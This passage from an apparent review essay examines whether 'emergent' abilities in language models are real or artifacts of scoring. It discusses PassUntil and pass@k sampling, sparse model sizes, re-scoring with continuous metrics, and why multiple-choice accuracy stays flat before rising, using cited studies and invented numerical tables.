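But chance accuracy is very low here. The sum of two four-digit numbers can take about 18,000 values, so a random guess is right about once in 18,000 tries. A model that got the easy first and last digits of a four-digit product right and picked the middle two at random would be correct once in 100 tries without being able to multiply. When a language model samples from its full list of tokens, its success rate is never zero, because every token has some probability. Even an untrained network that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would produce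 a given two-token answer about once in 2.5 billion tries. A success rate above zero is therefore weak evidence of an ability. How far the rate exceeds chance, and whether it grows steadily with model size, are more informative.

Adding test questions also doesn't remove the jump. If a longer test raises a small model's score from 0% to 0.1%, the curve looks the same on an ordinary axis. The original 2,000 questions were already enough to measure the 13-billion-parameter model's 8% score on three-digit addition to within about a percentage point, and the rise from there to 80% is far too big to be noise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also reports that the 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions. More questions can show that smaller models add correctly on rare occasions rather than never. This matters a great deal for forecasting, but the steep rise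 still needs another explanation.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Instead of writing more questions, researchers can let a model try each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version of this PassUntil. The model generates an answer, a program checks it, and the process repeats until *r* answers have passed. If that took *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is

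$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

In practice *r* is 1 or 2, and the researchers stop after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 for programming problems. The computing budget therefore limits the "infinite" resolution.

The formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed result most probable. But with such a small *r*, the estimate is too high on average. At a true rate of 0.1% and *r* = 1, a few lucky early successes raise the average estimate to about 0.7%. With *r* = 2, it is about 0.2%. Increasing *r* reduces this bias, but averaging over more questions does not.

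Hu and colleagues point out that a problem can have several correct solutions, and that a single solution can be split into tokens in several ways. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, allows three ways of writing "123". Sampling counts them all, while calculating the probability of the correct answer from the probabilities of its tokens can miss some. Sampling does not work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds too often for small improvements to be visible. It can also count lucky guesses as successes on open questions. On a BIG-Bench task that asks which film a row of emoji describes, small and large models were about equally likely to produce titles that are common words, such as "It", so the researchers removed those questions.

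They then trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and text, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. If the loss on every token of the answer falls as a power law at the same rate, the success rate should follow

$$\text{PU}(N) \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *α* are fitted constants. This is the formula for exact match again, and it makes log(−log PU) a straight line when plotted against log *N*. On programming problems, questions about dates and the emoji films, the points did lie close to a line. From the six smaller models in each series, the researchers predicted the score of the largest, either by fitting one curve to the average score or by fitting a separate curve to each question.

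| Task and series | Actual score | Prediction from one curve | Prediction from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| Programming, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Dates, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji films, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

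The 0.05% highlighted in the paper's abstract is the best of the four results and is probably partly luck. Separate curves helped on three tasks and hurt on the fourth. They help because questions differ so much in difficulty. The success rate on one programming problem rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while on another it rose from zero to 0.8%. For the hardest questions, which had too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers estimated the success rate from the loss on the reference answer.

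*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* credits PassUntil with making success on individual questions predictable from small models. The evidence covers only a small increase in scale, from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, or about 2.5 times as much training compute. The largest model still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. So the experiment shows that improvement is measurable and fairly regular long before a model becomes competent, but nobody had yet used the method to forecast a rise like GPT-3's from 8% to 80%.

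### Acceleration at high resolution

The straight line did not fit some other tasks. Hu and colleagues tested the same kind of models on eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately odd rules, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. The model has to work out the rule from four solved examples. On five of the eight tasks, log(−log PU) curved downwards as models grew, which means that improvement sped up, a pattern the researchers call accelerated emergence.

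Under the normal law, each doubling of the parameters divides −log PU by the same factor. In an invented example with a factor of 1.5, the values 9, 6, 4 and 2.7 correspond to success rates of 0.01%, 0.25%, 1.8% and 7%. Under accelerated emergence, the factor itself grows. If it grows from 1.5 to 2 and then 3, the values are 9, 6, 3 and 1, and the success rates are 0.01%, 0.25%, 5% and 37%. The two smallest models have the same results in both cases, so even precise measurements of them could not show which case applies. Accelerated emergence is therefore unpredictable, like a classic emergent ability, although it is smooth rather than sharp.

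Hu and colleagues also prove that a chain of steps cannot cause the acceleration if success on each step follows the normal law. Improvement on the whole chain then slows down relative to that law, or at best keeps pace with it, because the easy steps improve quickly at the start and the hardest step eventually limits progress. The proof is compatible with the argument that exact match makes steady progress look steep, because Hu and colleagues' formula already includes that effect, and accelerated emergence means improvement faster than the formula predicts.

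The researchers suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve with two such mechanisms fits the data more closely, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, and there are at most seven models to fit. They call their own check of this idea superficial. Each task also had only 20 questions, and even 100,000 attempts at each question can't show how a model would do on other questions. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even after 100,000 attempts per question. Their true success rates may be tiny or may be no better than guessing, and sampling at this scale can't show whether the ability is rare or absent.

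### Hundreds of millions of attempts

Later work has used much more sampling. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems. They tried each problem at least 16,384 times per model, continuing until they had 10 successes or 32,768 attempts, for a total of about 900 million answers. They estimate that the school problems alone took more than $112,000 of computing. However, their calculation uses 320,000 attempts per problem, while the text gives 32,000. Using the smaller number reduces the estimate to about $11,000.

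They report the results as pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a pass@100 of 10% and a pass@1,000 of 63%. The ability therefore appears at a much smaller model size in a plot of pass@1,000 than in a plot of single-attempt success rates.

Success rates on the school problems followed a smooth curve over about five orders of magnitude of training compute. To predict the largest model's single-attempt results reliably, the researchers needed at least one model within a factor of about 100 of its compute. That factor is much larger than Hu and colleagues' 2.5, but forecasts from smaller models failed, even though those models had visible success rates. OpenAI had reported a successful forecast for GPT-4 on a selection of programming problems across a factor of about 1,000. Pythia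 is a single model family, and the only public one the researchers found suitable, because the analysis requires many saved copies with known amounts of training.

Success rates also vary enormously from problem to problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a long tail of problems that Pythia models almost never solve. When a problem shows no success in *n* attempts, its rate is probably near or below 1/*n*, but it can't be estimated more precisely from those attempts alone. The researchers therefore fit a smooth distribution to the rates of all the problems and use its shape to estimate how the rates of the hardest ones are spread out. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show that this method puts too many problems near zero. Their replacement works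 directly with the counts of successes and attempts, and allocates more attempts to the hardest problems. With 10,000 attempts in total, its predictions came much closer than those of earlier methods to the results from 10,000 attempts *per problem*.

These methods estimate rare success rates with less compute, but they cannot show whether a small model lacks an ability entirely. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every problem has a success rate above zero, so their distribution excludes problems that the model cannot solve at all.

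### Steep slopes and steps

Having too few models is a problem even when every score is exact. The four GPT-3 models that outsiders could test in 2023 had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Here are two invented abilities, one that grows along an S-shaped curve and one that appears all at once at 100 billion parameters.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.35 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 13 | 34 | 70 | 175 |
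|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep slope | 0% | 0.1% | 4% | 13% | 50% | 81% | 96% |
| Step | 0% | 0.1% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 96% |

The two rows agree at all four available sizes, so more testing of those four models could not distinguish them. Only models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters could. In the original GPT-3 results, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% on three-digit addition, which is a single point in this gap and fits a gradual rise somewhat better than a sudden jump. With only one training run at each size, an unusually good or bad run can also distort the apparent trend.

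Few developers train dozens of models that differ only in size, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) pools 77 public models from 21 families. Because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, the researchers placed every model on a common scale calculated from its scores on standard benchmarks. Within a family, position on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers then tested four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve along the scale. Curves fitted only to weaker models, some of them barely above chance, often predicted where performance would rise steeply. The researchers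 also published predictions in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them against 20 newer models that September.

This is good evidence that sparse sampling made some gradual improvements look sudden, but weaker evidence about what happens within one model family. If each family improved suddenly at a slightly different point on the common scale, a curve through all the models together could still look smooth. The scale also consists of other abilities, and the researchers' predictions were much worse when they used training compute instead. The result therefore shows that these four abilities improve along with others, but not that a developer could predict them from model size alone.

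### Tens of thousands of curves

Some apparent jumps may come from looking at many curves and reporting the most striking ones. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that BIG-Bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families) multiply to only 88,000. Even that is too high, because most tasks use only a few of the metrics. With two metrics per task, there would be 4,400 curves.

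Chance alone could still make many of these curves look emergent. Suppose all the models were guessing on tests of 100 four-option questions. The largest model would score 35% or more, at least 10 points above chance, in just under 2% of cases. Among 4,400 independent curves this would happen about 70 times, and in many of them the smaller models would score near 25%, as the definition of emergence requires. Real curves are not independent, because different metrics score the same outputs, so the exact number means little.

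Chance can produce small late rises of this kind, but not the famous examples. A model that guesses on 100 such questions would have to score more than eight standard errors above the expected 25% to reach 60%. Doubtful cases are easy to check with a new set of questions, on which a lucky score should fall back towards 25%. Arithmetic has also passed a stricter check, because exact-match scores rose steeply in both GPT-3 and LaMDA, which different companies trained on different data.

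## What a change of metric can and cannot prove

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some steep curves become gradual when researchers score the same outputs differently. This does not settle whether the original jump was an artifact, because someone free to choose any metric can turn any rising curve into a straight line. The strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers chose the new metric and what they can predict with it.

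### Straightening a curve

Suppose that six models of increasing size take tests of two invented abilities, one that grows along an S-shaped curve and one that arrives abruptly. Besides the accuracy *a*, the table gives the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Parameters (billions) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
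|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual ability, accuracy | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Gradual ability, log-odds | −6.6 | −4.4 | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Abrupt ability, accuracy | 1% | 2% | 3% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Abrupt ability, log-odds | −4.6 | −3.9 | −3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Abrupt ability, rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Accuracy and log-odds give different but correct descriptions of the same models. Most of the growth in the gradual ability seems to occur between 4 and 64 billion parameters on the accuracy scale, while on the log-odds scale the ability grows by 2.2 at every step.

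Log-odds don't remove the other jump. The abrupt ability gains 6.4 between 4 and 16 billion parameters and at most 0.7 in any other step. But replacing each score with its rank among the six models does give a perfectly straight line. This always works as long as every model beats the one before it. If accuracy is a strictly increasing function *f* of *x*, the logarithm of model size, then the inverse of *f* turns each score back into *x*:

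$$f^{-1}(f(x)) = x$$

We therefore learn nothing about an ability from the fact that some transformation straightens its curve. The log-odds result is informative only because log-odds could have failed to straighten the curve, and they did fail for the abrupt ability.

The same argument counts against reading too much into steepness, since other transformations would make a straight line steep. A true discontinuity would remain under every continuous, strictly increasing transformation, but researchers cannot demonstrate one with a finite set of models. In the philosophical paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) prefers not to judge emergence by a curve's steepness and points out that a model has gained an ability whichever metric researchers use. But if steepness doesn't matter, "emergent" means little more than that large models can do something small ones can't.

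Schaeffer and colleagues also used metrics that cannot be calculated from accuracy. In the example of 98 plus 45, models A and B both had an accuracy of 0, so any transformation of accuracy gives them the same score, but their Brier scores differ. A new metric can therefore reveal real improvement. The transformation argument still applies in a weaker form, because a researcher who tries enough metrics will probably find one on which improvement looks smooth.

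### Metrics chosen in hindsight

Critics of the mirage paper made roughly this complaint. Nobody designed accuracy or exact match to produce jumps, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance after GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was well known, and they used a different metric for multiple-choice tasks. It is easy to find a smooth metric in hindsight but hard to name one before the large model exists.

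The metrics are ordinary. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already offered in BIG-Bench, and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers is an obvious idea. A better defence is that Schaeffer and colleagues, although they knew about the jump when they chose the metric, also tested their explanation on a pattern that had not guided the choice. They predicted how exact match and edit distance would each change with the length of the answer. Someone who had picked edit distance only for its smooth curve would have had no reason to expect exact match to fall by a constant factor with each extra digit, as it approximately did.

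Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Everyone knows to measure height for a hurdle, but Barak notes that many real tasks require several steps to succeed together, and people often don't know what the steps are until someone has solved the task. Good scientific practice can't remove this problem, so even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will solve. A forecaster who knows the success rate per step but not the number of steps can't work out the success rate on the whole task.

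A later experiment gives some idea of how much better a metric can look when it is chosen with hindsight. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* tested 80 measures of how closely a model's predictions follow an expert's written solution, and used them to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks. When the researchers chose the best combination of three measures using all the results, its average rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. When they chose the combination on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, the correlation was 0.78. With a single measure, it fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Most of the correlation therefore remained without hindsight, although no single measure was best for every task. The experiment compares different models rather than sizes of one model, so it is only indirect evidence about jumps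 in ability.

### Exact answers and partial credit

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but doubts that this makes them less important. Someone who asks a chatbot to add 15 and 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to test whether the model can add. Benchmarks also steer research, so they should reward the behaviour people want.

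This is a good reason to keep exact match, but it doesn't conflict with the metric-artifact hypothesis. A user needs to know whether the answer is right, while a developer who wants a warning needs to know whether small models are getting closer to the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise says that accuracy is often the right final metric but a poor diagnostic of hidden progress. Wei agrees that a smoother metric would matter a great deal if it could predict the exact metric.

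A smoother metric can also improve for the wrong reasons. In Berti and colleagues' example, 2724 is a near miss for 9724 by edit distance, although it is off by 7,000. If the sum is 10,000, an answer of 9,999 is off by only 1 but has every digit wrong. Edit distance and numerical distance rank these two mistakes in opposite orders, and it isn't obvious which order better reflects skill at addition. A model that forgets to carry a 1, for example, is using nearly the right procedure, and its answer is usually close by edit distance.

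Negative log-likelihood depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it avoids the problem of deciding which wrong answers are close. But it too can improve while the model still can't do the task. If a model knows only that a sum has four digits and spreads its probability evenly over the 9,000 candidates, its negative log-likelihood is ln 9,000, or about 9.1. If it then learns to get the first and last digits right but still guesses the middle two, 100 candidates remain and its negative log-likelihood halves to about 4.6. Smooth improvement on the easy digits doesn't show that the hard digits will improve smoothly as well, though defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably answer that getting the easy digits right is part of learning to add.

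Soft metrics don't always give smooth curves either. Wei points to a task involving transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large, hard-to-predict kink. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token.

### Re-reading the GPT-3 plots

Berti and colleagues also dispute that the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared. Apart from the irregular edit-distance curves, they object mainly to the plots that Schaeffer and colleagues made with extra test questions. These plots still use exact match, but their vertical axis is logarithmic instead of linear, as it was in the earlier plots. On a logarithmic axis, the rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as the rise from 10% to 100%. For answers of three to five digits, Berti and colleagues read the plots as showing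 accuracy below 10% for models with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters and near 100% for the largest, so they see no "evaporation" of the ability's sudden arrival.

Critics of the logarithmic plots are right that the exact-match jump is still there. But the logarithmic axis is appropriate here, because the formula predicts that the logarithm of exact match changes smoothly. The plots test whether the small models' tiny success rates fit that prediction. They cannot show that a rise of 90 percentage points is small, and the word "evaporate" in Schaeffer and colleagues' captions suggests more than the data support.

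The irregular edit-distance curves are harder to judge because a bump could be noise or a real change in the rate of improvement. Berti and colleagues redrew the plots without data on the spread of the results, so they too had to compare the curves by eye.

### When re-scoring is informative

Re-scoring is most informative when four conditions hold. First, the researchers apply the new metric to the same outputs, so that only the scoring differs. Second, they choose the metric before they see the curve it produces. Third, scores on the metric improve as the ability improves. Fourth, a curve fitted to small models correctly predicts the scores of larger models left out of the fit.

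Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3 clearly meets the condition about outputs. Its choice of metric and the link between edit distance and addition are open to the objections above, and it did not include a forecast for a held-out larger model. Wei asked for such a forecast, in which researchers would measure the loss and accuracy of small models, extrapolate the loss to a large one, and convert the extrapolated loss into an exact-match score. At the time, Wei knew of no substantial evidence that this would work.

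The conversion can magnify small errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will get each token right with probability 0.90 and the true figure is 0.85. For an answer of 20 independent tokens, the forecast is then 12% exact match and the result is 4%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up in this way when researchers go through an intermediate metric. They instead fit benchmark accuracy *Q* directly to training compute *C*:

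$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark, and on multiple-choice tests *Q* is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0. For example, if −ln *Q* starts at 3 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute, it falls to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, while accuracy rises from 5% to 22%, 47% and 69%. Hu and colleagues' law for success rates has the same shape, with model size in place of compute.

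Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the scores of held-out models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the largest was 5.6, on a set of school mathematics problems. A forecast like this is stronger evidence than a curve that looks smooth in hindsight. But the researchers fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They therefore predicted how scores would keep rising after the rise had begun, which is easier than predicting from flat scores when a rise will begin.

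They also tried a more flexible formula with one bend, of the kind Caballero and colleagues had proposed. Its average error was 2.5 points, and each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. So even good forecasts may not show whether the underlying trend has a break.

The measures based on expert solutions address Barak's problem more directly. Researchers give a model the solution and record how well it predicts each token, so a model that can't yet solve the task still gets credit for predicting individual steps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* used these measures to extrapolate accuracy from early training checkpoints over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. The written solution supplies the breakdown into steps that Barak says is often missing, but this means the forecast requires a solution, or at least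 a good attempt at one.

### Smoothness, predictability and internal change

Evidence that a model family's outputs changed smoothly with scale does not establish that someone could have predicted the jump, or that nothing new happened inside the models. These three conclusions are easy to confuse in this debate.

A smooth curve can still bend at an unexpected point, as in the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues found. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of task-specific scaling laws extrapolate reliably.

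Performance can also improve smoothly with scale when larger models contain a new mechanism. Suppose small models guess the middle digits of a sum from familiar patterns, while larger ones also have a mechanism for carrying. If this mechanism's influence on the output grows gradually with model size, the probability of the right answer will rise gradually too, even though the large models calculate in a way the small ones could not. A change in internal structure can also be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

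Abrupt changes in output can come from gradual internal change. Barak describes an experiment in which a network learned parity, which is whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string is odd or even. The network's weights on those positions grew more gradually than its error and loss fell. Both fell abruptly, even though loss is a continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the general point that behaviour and mechanism need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

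Krakauer and colleagues go further and think no accuracy curve, smooth or steep, can show whether an ability is emergent in their stricter sense, which concerns a model's internal representations. Their view leaves open the practical question of whether a developer could have predicted the ability.

### Recent verdicts and proposed checks

Recent reviews differ in how much they credit the metric explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language models that act as agents, presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, then describes the loss and token probabilities underlying the jumps as following a smooth, predictable power law. That claim goes further than the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, who did not measure GPT-3's loss on sums.

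*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that metrics explain some cases of emergence but not others. It bases this on sharp transitions that researchers have seen in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal representations of single training runs. It recommends using continuous metrics to test whether a reported transition is robust, but leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. This position is better supported than a general verdict for or against the metric-artifact hypothesis, because the published re-scorings cover only a few tasks and model families.

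*From Approximation to Emergence*, from July 2026, comes to a similar view and proposes four checks on any claim of emergence:

- **Metric:** replace exact match with a continuous score where possible.
- **Slice:** plot easy and hard questions separately, since a mixture can look flat while its parts move.
- **Prompt:** vary the prompts and remove the solved examples, to see whether the ability depends on them.
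- **Mechanism:** look for an internal quantity that starts to change before the score jumps.

A claim that survives all four is stronger, but the text does not present a metric effect and a new mechanism as mutually exclusive. A model might slowly learn several component skills and then combine them in a new way, while a pass-or-fail score makes the result look more sudden than it was.

The mechanism check is the most demanding. The internal quantity should be distinct from the score it is meant to explain, and researchers should be able to remove the ability by disabling the mechanism and bring it back by restoring the mechanism. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders never had for GPT-3 or PaLM. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against this kind of standard.

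## Why multiple-choice scores stay flat before they rise

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option more probability than any other option, so its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue that this dependence is a major reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the mirage paper, all worked on this later study, which corrects part of their earlier account.

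### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The calculation starts from the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the negative log-likelihood without its minus sign. Undoing the logarithm gives the answer's probability. It is often small, because the model spreads its probability over every text that its vocabulary allows, and most of these are not among the options. The test software then ignores everything except the listed options and works out the right answer's share of what remains:

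$$\text{share} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sum_{i} p_i}$$

The sum runs over all the listed options, including the right one. Accuracy and the Brier score are both calculated from these shares.

Suppose that three models of increasing size answer an invented question with four options:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
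| Probability of each of the other two | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −4.61 | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Right answer's share | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer doubles with each step up in model size, so its log-likelihood rises by 0.69 each time. But between the small and the medium model, the probability of the strongest wrong option nearly quadruples, so the right answer's share of the probability across the options falls. Accuracy stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. If the wrong option's probability had stayed at 0.012, the medium model would have answered correctly. So we could forecast the right answer's probability perfectly and still not know at what size models start to get this question right.

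With four options, the model always picks the correct one if its share is above 0.5 and never picks it if its share is below 0.25. Between those values, the result also depends on how the other three options split the rest. A share of 0.4 is enough if they have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5.

When the options are phrases rather than letters, the software often also adjusts for length, because long texts tend to be less probable than short ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a procedure that corrects each option's probability for its length in characters. If the correction divides the log-likelihood by the length, a 10-character option with a log-likelihood of −5 scores −0.5 and a 30-character option with a log-likelihood of −12 scores −0.4, so the less probable option wins.

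### Correlations with compute, question by question

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much each step of the calculation weakens the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. They used five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, a collection of school science questions. For each question, they calculated the correlation between compute and score across the models in a family. A rank correlation of 1 means the score rises every time compute does. In the invented example, it is 1 for the log-likelihood but 0.5 for the right answer's share and the Brier score, because these two get worse before they improve.

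On ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities did not change the rank correlations, because it preserves the order of the models. When the researchers renormalised the probabilities over the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching from these renormalised probabilities to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the results, the metrics ranked in this order, from strongest correlations to weakest, at least 82% of the time.

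The method itself causes part of the extra drop under accuracy, because each answer is scored only as right or wrong. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the rank correlation with scale is 0.58, even though nothing irregular has happened. This effect doesn't explain the drop from probabilities to shares, since both are continuous.

Only Pythia and Cerebras-GPT included a range of model sizes. For the other families, the researchers mainly compared checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, so more compute meant more training rather than a larger model. The weakening appeared in both kinds of comparison, which suggests that it doesn't depend on whether the extra compute goes into model size or training.

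### How this revises the metric-artifact hypothesis

The mirage paper's remedy for multiple-choice tests was the Brier score, which removed the jumps from LaMDA's results. According to the later study, the Brier score does not restore predictability. The score is continuous, but it is calculated from the options' shares of the probability, which already depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Because nearly any probability of the right answer can go with nearly any share, no later step in the calculation can undo the effect of the wrong options.

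The two results are compatible because the Brier score can turn a sudden rise into a gradual one and still follow compute too loosely for a forecast. The original hypothesis also assumed that the model's outputs improve smoothly while the scoring rule hides the improvement. In the invented example, however, the medium model is worse than the small one at telling the right answer from the strongest wrong one. Its accuracy of 0 hides the rise in the right answer's probability, but the model made no progress at choosing between the options.

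This also weakens the case for treating log-likelihood as the true measure of the ability. If a larger model gives all four options twice as much probability, the log-likelihood of the right answer improves by 0.69, but the model is no better at choosing the right one. It may only have learned the answer format or what kind of text belongs there. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. Log-likelihood may therefore be easy to predict partly because it includes improvements that don't help a model choose the right answer.

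It is less clear how far wrong options explain the curves of whole benchmarks. The researchers argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong options do not average out, because accuracy depends on which option is most probable on each question, and this is hard to tell from the wrong options' average probability. This is true, but for accuracy on a whole benchmark to stay flat and then jump, wrong options would have to gain probability on many questions at once and lose it again at about the same scale. Correlations on single questions do not show whether this happens.

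The researchers suggest fitting a separate scaling law to the probability of each wrong option on every question. They leave open whether this would work, because those probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude at any given probability of the right answer. They also did not test a forecast on larger, held-out models, although they had results for whole model families.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

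Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose a way in which a whole benchmark could stay flat. They tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks with emergent abilities: MMLU and five tasks from BIG-Bench, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. Their metric is a variant of the Brier score that treats all the wrong options as one. For a test of *K* questions,

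$$\text{TC Brier} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(1 - s_t)^2$$

where $s_t$ is the right answer's share on question *t*, and TC stands for "target-conditioned". The minus sign makes higher scores better. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives each of four options a quarter scores −0.56. Wu and Lo chose this version because they saw no reason to prefer one way of dividing the remaining probability among the wrong options over another.

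They then marked by hand the compute at which each accuracy curve starts to rise sharply, about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU. They averaged each question's score over all the models below this threshold, ranked the questions from easiest to hardest, and divided them into ten equal groups, or three for some analyses.

On the hard questions, performance fell with compute and then rose, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. On the easy ones it rose, fell, and then rose again for good, from roughly the point where overall accuracy took off. An invented example with the right answer's average share shows how this could produce a flat curve:

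| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Hard questions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| All questions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The overall figure does not move until both groups improve together, although the models change a lot before that.

With the continuous metric, scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply, while the curve for the Persian questions became smooth. When Wu and Lo used probabilities over the whole vocabulary, without renormalising over the answer options, the sharp rise in arithmetic disappeared too, and performance on arithmetic and Persian no longer fell with compute in any group. This fits Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' account, which attributes these patterns to competition between the answer options. On MMLU, however, the rise stayed sharp even without renormalising, probably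 because the prompt contained five solved examples. After seeing these, even a small model may put most of its probability on the letters A to D, so renormalising changes little. Neither using a continuous metric nor dropping the renormalisation explains away the jump on MMLU. Du and colleagues also found a threshold on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, when they plotted scores against pretraining loss.

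### Is the pattern real?

Wu and Lo suggest that the hard questions contain distractions that mislead medium-sized models. Their example is an MMLU question that asks which way heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but smaller models gave it an average of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". But they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the negation does not explain that choice.

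Wu and Lo compare the trend on easy questions to double descent, in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. The comparison is doubtful because the errors in double descent typically rise around the size at which a network can just fit its whole training set, and a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens is nowhere near that size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) notes that the causes of U-shaped scaling are not well understood, and traces one case in small networks to changes in the odds that a training run succeeds.

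The grouping itself may cause part of the pattern. Wu and Lo ranked the questions by how well the models below the threshold answered them, then plotted the performance of those same models. If these models mostly guess, the "easy" questions are the ones they happened to guess right. For example, one question in the easiest MMLU group asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, while one in the hardest group asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%.

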